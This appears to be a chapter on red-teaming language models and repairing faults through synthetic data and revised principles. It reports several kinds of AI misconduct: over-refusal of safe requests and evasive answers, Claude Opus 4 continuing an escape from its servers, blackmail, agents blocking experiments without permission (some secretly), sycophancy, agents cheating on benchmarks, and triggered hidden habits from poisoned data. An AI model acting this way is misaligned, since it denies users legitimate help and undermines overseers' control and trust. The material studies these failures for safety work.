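What testers find also depends on their access. Astra's outside testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, which ordinary users can't. In much of OpenAI's internal red-teaming, testers could also see the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' policies. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that obtained help with developing software exploits, and the company took measures against them. These jailbreaks may not have met the outside organisations' criteria, but a report that covered only the outside testing would have left them out.

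A report of no findings is most informative when it also gives the number of testers, their expertise, their hours and their access. Planted weaknesses would help too, as planted defects do in a spot-check. If a team finds a deliberately weakened safeguard within a day, its failure to find anything else is stronger evidence that there was little else to find.

### Failures that fit no harm category

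A red-teamer can use a single transcript to prove that a model gives dangerous instructions. Faults of tone or character are harder to document because each answer may be acceptable by itself. For example, a model that adds a moral remark to every fourth reply is preachy, even though one such remark in a reply about diet is not a defect.

To show this, a tester needs a set of ordinary conversations and something to compare them with. If the previous model moralised in 5% of conversations and the new one does so in 25%, the new model has a 91% chance of moralising at least three times in 20 conversations, while the old one has an 8% chance. Twenty conversations are therefore enough to justify a suspicion, but the finding is the whole set, and a form with fields for only one prompt, one answer and one category cannot record it.

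Testers told to provoke harm are also less likely to have the conversations in which such faults appear, and the scoring can reward the faults. Ganguli and colleagues tested a system that wrote 16 answers to each message and showed the red-teamer the two that a preference model rated least harmful. It was the hardest of their systems to attack, but they noticed that it tended to resist attacks by being evasive. A tester who checked only for harmful answers would have approved of it.

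Scale's practice of counting unnecessary refusals as failures catches part of this, but not condescending answers that eventually help. Microsoft's red team went further with Phi-3, asking whether the model might make users uncomfortable and whether users were likely to trust it. The answers helped determine where to focus further safety training. Testers answer such questions from their own reactions. The people who found early versions of Claude Sonnet 5 preachy were reporting this kind of reaction, as were the testers who felt that a 2025 update to GPT-4o was slightly off.

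One person's unease may be a matter of taste, so a team should have several people talk to the old and new models without knowing which is which and then say what bothered them. If they independently describe the same thing, the team has a finding, even if nobody can yet say which rule the model has broken.

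## Turning findings into new training data

A finding describes only one or a few conversations, and retraining a model on a single corrected conversation would change very little. Developers therefore rely on amplification, in which a model expands one human finding into many synthetic training examples. The full process is to record the failure, decide what type it is, generate varied prompts that might trigger it, write good answers to them, mix the new examples with ordinary training data, retrain the model, and test it again. People once did much of this work, but models can now do nearly all of it, sometimes including discovering the failure.

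### Constitutional AI's attack prompts

Anthropic built an early version of this loop from its crowdworkers' attacks. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) started with 42,496 human-written attack prompts and had a pretrained model write 140,335 more by showing it a few examples at a time.

A model trained only to be helpful answered all 182,831 prompts. It then criticised and revised each answer four times, guided each time by one of 16 principles chosen at random, which produced about 731,000 revised answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app. Its revised answer instead explained that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy.

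Bai and colleagues mixed these with two answers to each of 135,296 ordinary requests to keep the trained model helpful. The ordinary examples made up about 27% of the total. Helpfulness was at risk because each round of revision raised the answers' harmlessness scores but lowered their helpfulness scores.

No person labelled the revised answers as harmful or harmless, but the researchers read samples and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were still generally better. Crowdworkers also talked to the trained models and chose between their replies.

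A model that writes new prompts from a few examples tends to produce prompts much like those examples. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a system that instead finds jailbreaks in real users' conversations with chatbots, sorts their tactics into 5,700 clusters, and combines several tactics in each new attack. Pairs alone would give about 16 million combinations. The researchers used the system to build a public dataset of 262,000 prompts and answers.

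### Phi-3's break-fix cycle

Microsoft went through the loop several times with its Phi-3 models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* calls this a "break-fix" cycle and divides it into five stages:

1. Assemble safety data by improving public datasets and making new ones for risks that the red team has reported.
2. Train the model on this data, mixed with ordinary preference data.
3. Run benchmarks for safety and general quality, and choose the best candidates.
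4. Have the red team attack the candidates.
5. Identify the remaining weaknesses and begin again.

GPT-4 rewrote some of the answers in the public datasets. Microsoft also trained several versions on different mixtures of data before choosing one for the red team, so the human testers didn't spend time on weak candidates.

After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average. Microsoft measured this on prompts that the red team had used, and the paper does not say whether it kept those prompts out of training. Because the new datasets addressed the red team's reports, Microsoft may have trained the models on some of the test prompts or on close variants. Suppose 60% of the test prompts overlapped with the training data in this way, and harmful answers fell by 95% on those prompts and by 45% on the rest. The average fall would still be 75%, but the 45% figure would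 better predict how the models respond to new attacks.

Microsoft says the repeated rounds reduced many more risks than a single round could have. This is plausible, because the red team has to test the repaired model to find the weaknesses that the repair left or created. But comparing the models before and after the whole cycle cannot show how much of the improvement came from repetition and how much came from more safety data.

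### One failure in an automated loop

In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) automate nearly the whole loop. Their Automated Alignment Agent, developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme, needs only one example of unsafe behaviour, such as a model answering a factual question correctly, then apologising and changing its answer when the user insists it is wrong.

A3 begins with a hypothesis about why the conversation led to the failure, then proposes others, each at most two changes away from an earlier one. In this example, one might change the topic from geography to medicine, and another might have the user claim to be an expert.

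For each hypothesis, A3 generates 20 queries that should provoke the failure and 20 harmless counterparts. In the counterparts to this example, the model's first answer really is wrong, so the model should accept the correction. Before proposing the next hypothesis, A3 checks how often the model failed on the queries for earlier hypotheses and how often it was too defensive on their counterparts.

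A3 expands the single example into about 2,000 to 2,400 queries over ten rounds, with five or six hypotheses per round. It uses 70% of the queries for training, 20% for validation and 10% for a final test. The final test uses different hypotheses from the other two sets, which makes it harder to pass by learning one pattern.

The agent then retrains the model repeatedly, each time adjusting the training settings, the weight of each hypothesis and the share of ordinary data. The ordinary data is the model's own earlier answers to general requests, which help preserve its existing behaviour. The goal is a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on tests of general ability, with as few false alarms as possible.

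On the final test for this kind of sycophancy, a repaired Qwen model with 7 billion parameters failed 5.3% of the time and was too defensive in 1.1% of harmless cases. On an independent sycophancy benchmark, its sycophancy rate fell only from 68% to 42%, while its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The two tests measure sycophancy differently, but the gap suggests that unfamiliar hypotheses from the same generator are still easier than a test that other people designed.

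A simpler method worked less well against jailbreaks that combine several tricks. Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the tenth that produced the worst answers, and trained the model on corrected versions of those answers. The model still failed on 12.7% of the final test.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the right mixture depends on the model. Settings that suited Qwen cut a Llama model's score on the same knowledge test from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this by devoting 85% of Llama's training to ordinary data, but the rate of sycophancy then fell by only a little over 2 percentage points. They therefore recommend putting safety examples into the main post-training data instead of adding them to a finished model.

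### Agents that design the repair

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents invent the training method as well as the data. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, and assigned five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to each. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. It could see the other agents' results before trying again. The agents worked for up to 48 hours and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

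Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the agent's method had covered:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. If a method covers 80% of the distance on two jailbreak benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore scored zero for a method that stopped some kinds of attack but did nothing against another. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise.

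With the full set, the leading method for each of the ten failures also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven failures they worked on, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

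In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 made training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had around 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. By comparison, the open Tülu 3 model used roughly 300,000 preference pairs.

After this training, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had used scores on this audit to choose its dataset, so the 65% is probably a little too high. The early version had also received some supervised alignment training beforehand. A small dataset can therefore do much to repair ten known failures, but production training has to cover many more.

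The agents also need a benchmark to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that some failures have none, because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models. Human red-teaming is most useful for these failures. The researchers suggest building a tool that would turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test for the agents to work on.

### Who checks the expanded data

In the automated loops, other models check most of the data. Claude Sonnet 4 judges the answers of the model that A3 is repairing. To make judging easier, A3 gives the judge each query's safety label and a description of a good response. This makes the judge more accurate when the label is right, but if A3 has wrongly labelled a harmless query as unsafe, the judge will count a needless refusal as a success. The retest could repeat the mistake, because its queries come from the same generator.

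Chen, Wen and Kirchner used one monitor to check each agent's code for banned data and another to compare the code with the agent's description of its method. A separate monitor later checked all 1,601 attempts for cheating and found it in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it had made training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of the methods the researchers reported came from the cheating attempts. The benchmarks are still needed to measure whether the examples teach good behaviour, because the monitors only enforce the rules of the experiment.

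A model used as a filter can also share the fault it is supposed to filter out. When Kutasov and colleagues were trying to repair Claude's tendency to blackmail, they filtered the new examples with the preference model from Claude's ordinary training. This worked even less well than filtering with the judge model, which had helped only modestly. They think the preference model, like Claude, was poor at judging what behaviour was appropriate in these situations.

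People could check A3's work without reading every query. Its 50 to 60 hypotheses would fit on a few pages, and a mistake in one of them affects 40 queries. A reviewer who read all the hypotheses, plus two queries and two counterparts for each, would read at most 240 queries. The original finding is also worth rechecking, because if someone has mistaken a parody for dangerous misinformation, amplification will teach the model to refuse parodies.

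### Repairs that cover the example but not the type

Several of Anthropic's repairs show how much fixing a problem depends on finding its cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it were the AI in a fictional scenario from Anthropic's research, and mentioned Jones Foods, an invented chicken company. According to the model's system card, about 150,000 transcripts from that research had entered the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction.

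Anthropic added a targeted dataset to the model's training. The dataset paired prompts from the research with answers based on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had not learned from the transcripts. This removed most, but not all, of the unwanted behaviour.

Early versions of Opus 4 also followed harmful instructions in the system prompt, which a developer gives a model before a conversation. They would even look for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. This seemed to explain the failure, but Anthropic doubted it was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several different changes to the training.

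Developers can also run out of time to train a problem away before release. When Opus 4 believed it had already begun to escape from Anthropic's servers, it usually continued. Anthropic added training against this behavior very late, and the released model still largely had the problem.

In the blackmail case, Kutasov and colleagues eventually reduced misconduct in their tests to about 1% by training on 85 million tokens of near copies of those tests, in which the assistant explained its ethical reasoning. Training on the advice conversations, which are much less like the tests, had the same result with 3 million tokens, and the model also did better on a broader audit.

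Among Anthropic's released models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on the near copies. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training on near copies had made the test less useful for predicting problems elsewhere.

Kutasov and colleagues still think such direct training makes sense for a narrow fault, like weakness to one particular jailbreak. For broader faults, Anthropic now starts by testing possible causes, for example by retraining without a suspect part of the data. It then looks for a fix that also works on a test unlike the new training data, and watches for side effects when it applies the fix to a full training run. If the cause is a badly written principle, Anthropic may have to change the principle as well as the data.

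Fixing one failure can leave related ones in place, so a model that no longer blackmails engineers may still overrule them. After Anthropic had largely fixed the blackmail, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched simulated workplaces for other misconduct and read the transcripts by hand. In one scenario, an AI agent has objected to an experiment its team plans to run. Claude Opus 4.8 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 5 of 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 11 of 20, and both told the team. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did it secretly in 11 of 20 runs. The researchers had looked for scenarios that provoke failures, so these figures don't estimate how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

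### Harmless requests that the model refuses

If every new training example ends in a refusal, the model may also learn to refuse safe requests that resemble attacks. XSTest, a public benchmark, measures this with 250 safe requests, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* gives XSTest results for several models.

| Model | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
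|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |

The Phi-3 figures are for the finished models. Without results from before the break-fix cycle, they cannot show how many of the needless refusals the cycle caused. Models that refuse more unsafe requests generally refuse more safe ones too, but they do not have to refuse many. Llama 3 refused slightly more unsafe requests than Phi-3-medium and only about a fifth as many safe ones.

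The effect of over-refusal on users depends on how often they make safe requests that look unsafe. Suppose 100,000 requests include 100 unsafe ones and 1,000 safe ones like those in XSTest. Phi-3-small would refuse about 18 more of the unsafe requests than Phi-3-medium, and 140 more of the safe ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm answering those 18 unsafe requests could do.

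A3 and *WildTeaming at Scale* deal with this problem by pairing harmful requests with harmless lookalikes that the model should answer, so that it learns which part of a request should matter. After each repair, a developer also has to measure both how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

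### Failures that survive outside the test

Sometimes a model stops failing a test but still has the underlying problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. Earlier research had shown that such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis. The team then tried to repair the model by training it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat.

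After the full 10,000, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary test questions at most about 0.1% of the time. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 0.41%, or about ten answers in 2,400. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect is small, but it shows that the formatting instruction brought back some of what the model had learned from the flawed code.

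The effect was much larger when the flawed code and the harmless chat were in the same dataset. With 20% flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when it had to use the Python format. On the ordinary test the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when flawed code made up 90% of the data. A developer who used only the ordinary test would have concluded that the mixture was safe.

Adding clean data can even bring out a hidden habit. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model on lists of numbers that contained a trigger and carried a hidden tendency to answer in German. When trained only on these lists, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added clean lists without the trigger, the model started answering in German, and adding more clean lists strengthened the habit.

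The researchers explain this with a simple regression model. If every example contains both the number task and the trigger, training cannot separate their effects, and the model tends to associate the habit with the task. Adding clean examples of the same task without the trigger leads the model to associate the habit with the trigger instead. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data weakened it without removing it. Harmless lookalikes help a model distinguish good requests from bad ones, but if faulty examples remain in the dataset, the same contrast can teach it when to misbehave. Finding and removing the faulty examples is therefore safer than adding enough clean ones to outnumber them.

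A developer that knows which data caused a fault can more easily design a test of the repaired model under similar conditions. Anthropic did this with Opus 4. The fictional transcripts had used an unusual format for the AI's private reasoning, so the company asked the repaired model to reason in that format. On several measures, the model was no less aligned than with its normal format.

### Regression tests and held-out findings

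A repaired fault can come back when later training changes the model. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether theirs would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers can check for returning faults with regression tests, which repeat old attacks on each new version.

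OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and also ran new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The developer has to run each old attack more than once. If an attack still works 10% of the time, it takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. The developer also has to keep some variants of each attack out of the training data. Otherwise, the model may pass the regression test because it has learned those prompts, and the result will have the same weakness as Phi-3's 75% figure.

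Google protects some of its tests by restricting what developers learn from them. A group outside the development team runs these "assurance evaluations," usually at major milestones, and strictly controls the test data. Only high-level insights go back into training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* model card describes a similar rule for human red-teaming, under which specialists outside the model team pass on their high-level findings.

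Under such a rule, developers might learn that the model gives dangerous medical advice during role-play, but not which conversations revealed it. They would have to generate their own examples, and the original conversations could then test whether the fix covers that type of failure. But a short description leaves out details that could help diagnose the failure. Developers who had heard only that Opus 4 invented facts about its training might not have traced the problem to the fictional transcripts. One compromise is to give developers a few full transcripts and keep the rest for testing.

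Developers can overfit to a test without seeing its prompts if they use it to choose between many versions of a model. Suppose 20 versions all have a true failure rate of 10%, and each is tested on 200 prompts. If their chance errors are independent, the best-scoring version will appear to fail only about 6% of the time. The developer can get a fair estimate by testing that version again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

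## Turning findings into revised principles

If the instructions that the generator and judge model follow are faulty, new training examples fix the problem only temporarily, because the next dataset will have the same fault. The developer has to change the instructions, which may be a passage of the constitution, a line in a grading rubric or the generator's prompt. The generator then regenerates the affected data.

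### Deciding whether the rule is at fault

A model can misbehave because it broke a sensible rule, followed one reasonable reading of an unclear rule, or followed a clear rule that turns out to be bad. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how OpenAI handles these cases using the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. When training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. It also revises passages when reasonable readings of them lead to different behaviour.

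A developer can sort findings by showing several readers the rule, the prompt and the answer. The readers judge separately whether the answer follows the rule and whether it is good.

| Does the answer follow the rule? | Is it a good answer? | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model broke the rule | Training data, rewards or tests |
| Readers disagree | No | The rule is unclear | Its wording |
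| Yes | No | The rule is wrong or lacks an exception | Its content |
| No | Yes | The rule is too strict | Its content |
| No rule applies | No | The principles have a gap | Add a rule |

The people who wrote a rule shouldn't judge whether it is clear, because they remember what they meant. Red-teamers rarely report good answers that break a rule, because nothing seems to have gone wrong. These cases are more likely to surface when a judge model gives a low score to an answer that people like.

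Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from many departments approve the final version. Dozens of people have written parts of it.

### An invented example

Suppose a constitution contains this rule:

> **Before:** Point out risks and ethical concerns that the user may have overlooked.

Testers complain that the model is preachy. When they ask for a beef stew recipe, it adds a remark about the alcohol in the wine and another about the environmental cost of beef. Five readers agree that the answer follows the rule, and none of them likes it. The rule is therefore at fault, and its writers redraft it:

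> **After:** Mention a risk or ethical concern once, if the user probably doesn't know about it and it could change their decision. Warnings about things people already know make the important ones easier to miss.

The generator rewrites the answers it produced under the old rule. The judge model has to rank answers again, because its old rankings favoured answers with the remarks about stew. People then compare old and new answers to the same prompts. The remarks should be gone, but someone who already takes paracetamol and asks for a cold remedy should still learn that many remedies contain it.

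The writers also have to look for new conflicts. A constitution with 30 rules has 435 pairs of rules, but changing one rule affects only the 29 pairs that include it. The generator can write a few test prompts for each of those 29 pairs. One prompt might test the changed rule against a rule about respecting users' instructions by having a user ask which cold remedy to take with paracetamol and add "no warnings, please". The two rules conflict, so the writers add that the model should leave out warnings on request unless someone could be seriously hurt.

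OpenAI settles some conflicts in the Spec itself. The rule against lying, for instance, addresses its conflict with the rule about warmth by allowing politeness but not white lies. The Spec also pairs good answers with bad ones to show where a boundary lies. In one example, where a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the assistant provides the plan in the good answer but first asks the user to consider the ethics in the bad one.

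### Using disagreements to edit a policy

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early method for finding unclear rules. Policy experts wrote a rule about what users may post and labelled a small set of examples. GPT-4 read the rule and labelled the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differed, the experts asked GPT-4 to explain its labels, clarified the rule, and ran the test again. OpenAI said this cut policy development from months to hours.

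The method is good at revealing ambiguity, but it can't show that a rule is wrong, because the experts and the model may apply a bad rule in the same way. The experts also need new examples for a final test, since they have edited the wording to fit the original ones.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) presents a successor, a pair of open models that read a policy together with the content they judge. Older classifiers learn a policy indirectly from thousands of labelled examples, so developers have to retrain them whenever the policy changes. With the newer models, an expert can change a sentence of the policy and see the effect at once. OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments. The company often launches products under strict policies and adjusts those policies as it learns more about the risks.

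These models still make many mistakes. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* tested whether models could apply several policies to each item and get all of them right. Safety Reasoner did so for 52.2% of items and the larger open model for 46.3%. The test is demanding, since a model that is right 88% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only about 53% of the time if its errors were independent. Even so, some disagreements between experts and a model will come from the model misreading a clear policy.

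In synthetic post-training, rewording the policy may be worthwhile even then, because the model that misreads it also writes or ranks the data. This depends partly on whom the text is for. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution mainly for Claude, while OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people.

OpenAI later applied the idea to the Model Spec in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed at least five prompts on subjects where opinions differ, and ranked four possible answers to each prompt. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with it about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

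Some disagreements required only clarifying the Spec, because people wanted what OpenAI had already intended but the wording allowed another reading. Others would have required changing a principle. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, and it was less willing to change the rules with the most authority.

OpenAI tried two ways of drafting changes to the Spec. In one, a researcher read participants' rankings and explanations and proposed edits. In the other, a model proposed edits, applied the edited Spec to the same answers, and kept the edits that increased agreement with the participants. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read the explanations of a much larger group, and the automated results depend on which model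 interprets the Spec.

Participants were not asked under either method whether they approved of the final wording. They also judged conversations one at a time, which can hide a rule's wider effects. Helping one user write a persuasive political message may seem harmless, but a rule that permits it might allow manipulation on a large scale. OpenAI's internal reviewers considered such risks before they accepted changes.

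### Principles drafted by a model

*IterAlign* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses models to draft principles from red-team failures. It tests a model with attack prompts from existing collections, including the one by Ganguli and colleagues, and GPT-3.5 picks out the bad answers. GPT-4 then proposes principles that would have prevented them. The tested model revises its answers to follow these principles and is trained on the revisions, and the cycle repeats with the next batch of attacks.

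Early principles were general, such as not encouraging violence, and later ones were more specific. By round 78 for Vicuna-7B, GPT-4 was recommending that the model double-check its calculations. A human editor would probably have deleted one of the published "constitutions" for a larger Vicuna model, because it is mostly a comment that a message was neutral and contained no harmful language.

Vicuna-7B's score on a harmlessness benchmark rose from 79% to 93%, or eight more correct choices out of 58. It answered only one more helpfulness question and two more honesty questions correctly. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, trained against a different set of attacks, gained 12 percentage points in harmlessness but lost 8 in honesty (five questions) and 5 in helpfulness (three questions). The researchers ran each experiment once, so losses this small could be due to chance. Still, they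 are a reason to test a new principle on more than the failures that prompted it.

Chen and colleagues argue that their method avoids the biases of whoever writes a constitution. But the method uses GPT-3.5 to pick out bad answers and GPT-4 to diagnose what was wrong with them, so it replaces the writer's biases with those of the models. They acknowledge that the repaired model probably can't become much safer than the stronger model that guides it, and suggest that human experts could replace the stronger model.

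### Correcting the step that caused the fault

Sometimes the fault is in one of the pipeline's prompts rather than in the principles. After their 100-item audit, Yao and colleagues traced recurring failures to the stage that had caused them so they could improve later versions of the pipeline. They blamed the question-writing instructions when questions were unanswerable or gave away the answer, the instructions for writing misleading documents when those documents were weak, and the filters when documents were wrongly labelled.

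It can be hard to tell which stage to correct. By majority vote, the items failed the four checks 16 times in total, but only six items were unusable, so a typical bad item failed two or three checks. One early mistake could explain this, since a vague question makes it harder to say which documents are irrelevant or misleading. It makes sense to correct the earliest suspect stage first and see which failures remain.

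Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic data based on a list of traits. To teach "appropriate agency", the generator wrote conversations in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests. Each conversation was reasonable on its own, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

The team thinks this happens when every example shows a situation that calls for the trait, because the model can then learn to display the trait everywhere. The trait document that worked best also explained when not to follow a trait and how to weigh traits against each other, though the team didn't test these explanations separately. The team also built a tool that has a model look for recurring patterns in batches of data and then count how common they are.

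A suspicious pattern isn't always the cause of a fault. The team suspected that the model endorsed users' delusions because many training answers began by validating the user's feelings. It removed those answers and retrained the model. Such openings fell from 26% to 20% of the model's answers, but the model endorsed delusions about as often as before. Only adding a rule against validating feelings would have made the model colder without solving the problem.

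### Published revisions and their causes

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their principles in public, but they rarely name the finding behind a particular change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe these updates to the Model Spec:

| Date | Change | Reason or purpose given |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Agents should stay within an agreed scope and limit side effects | Release of ChatGPT agent and related research |
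| September 2025 | Clearer wording in several sections | Included input from the collective alignment survey |
| October 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania, and a section discouraging emotional reliance | Users' well-being |
| December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | Teenagers' need for clearer boundaries and more support |
| August 2026 | Guidance on false premises, and removal of advice for older models | Clarity and outdated text |

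The survey is the only documented set of human judgments that led to edits. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about the February 2025 version, refers more generally to feedback and lessons from real use. OpenAI also planned to add cases from real use to its tests, especially cases that neither its models nor the Spec fully handled.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution was a response to broader problems with its old guidelines. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), one of the main problems was that Claude struggled to apply the guidelines to new situations.

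An earlier example comes from character training, in which researchers adjusted traits after checking their effects on the model. Anthropic had trained previous models to deny being sentient or to avoid the subject. For Claude 3, it used a trait that described AI sentience as a difficult and uncertain question. Anthropic said it wanted the model to explore the question, but did not mention any specific conversations that led to the change.

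### GPT-4o and the missing test for sycophancy

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had already written in the Model Spec that its models should not be sycophantic, so the model had broken an existing rule.

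The update combined several changes involving memory, newer data and user feedback, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose the rewards originally favour a frank answer over a flattering one by 0.25 points, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.1. The frank answer still scores higher after any one or two of the changes, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.05.

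Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety tests, and experienced staff talked to the model. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared reactions to it with reactions to the existing model. The behavioural evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update.

Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

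The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people rate flattery highly in training, they will probably rate it highly in the trial too.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

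Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, concludes that OpenAI had no measurement showing that something was wrong, and that researchers naturally trust numbers over a gut feeling. Lambert also thinks the case shows the value of a written specification. Some respected people in AI suspected OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose, but the Spec had already stated the opposite intention.

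OpenAI announced these changes to its process:

- Problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception can block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Spot-checks and hands-on testing carry more weight in the final decision.
- Volunteers may try some models in an "alpha" phase before release.
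- The company will improve its automated evaluations and user trials, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Spec.
- It will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, which test as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. These can reveal a rule that a model usually breaks, but will often miss one that it breaks only occasionally.

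The GPT-4o case may also have influenced the Spec. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The Spec's October 2025 update covered emotional reliance and how to respond to delusions without reinforcing them. The release notes do not mention the case, so the connection is unconfirmed.

### Whether teaching reasons works better than adding examples

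Adding new examples is a more precise fix than revising a principle. A developer can aim a few thousand examples at one fault and remove them if they cause trouble. Revising a principle changes everything the generator writes from it. This can prevent faults that no one has found yet, but it can also spoil behaviour that was fine, so the developer has to test more widely.

*Teaching Claude Why* is the best evidence that changing the generator's instructions can have a larger effect than adding more examples of good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues compared two datasets that both showed an assistant resisting temptation. Misconduct was 15% after training on the first and about 3% after training on the second, which was generated with an added temporary instruction. They tried six instructions on single themes, such as honesty or deference to human decisions, and one that combined several themes,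 which worked best. The results were similar when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

They attribute the improvement to the ethical reasoning in the new answers. But the generator was also instructed to be transparent, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people, so the new answers may have taught somewhat different values as well as better reasons. The experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

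Kutasov and colleagues also taught models the principles directly, through synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that follow it. This reduced blackmail in their tests from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Models generally learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. But the models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, so they had not fully adopted the values they could describe.

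Google DeepMind's results with Gemini 3 Flash are more mixed. Documents about the model's traits also taught it to name those traits much better than example conversations did, but early versions could list the traits without reliably showing them in conversation. Example conversations improved behaviour on all four of the team's safety tests, and documents improved it on most of them. Many early attempts with documents also severely damaged the model's general abilities.

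The two teams used different models, data and tests, which may explain some of the difference. Both found that documents and examples often work better together. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. In such cases the developer has to correct the reward, as with GPT-4o.

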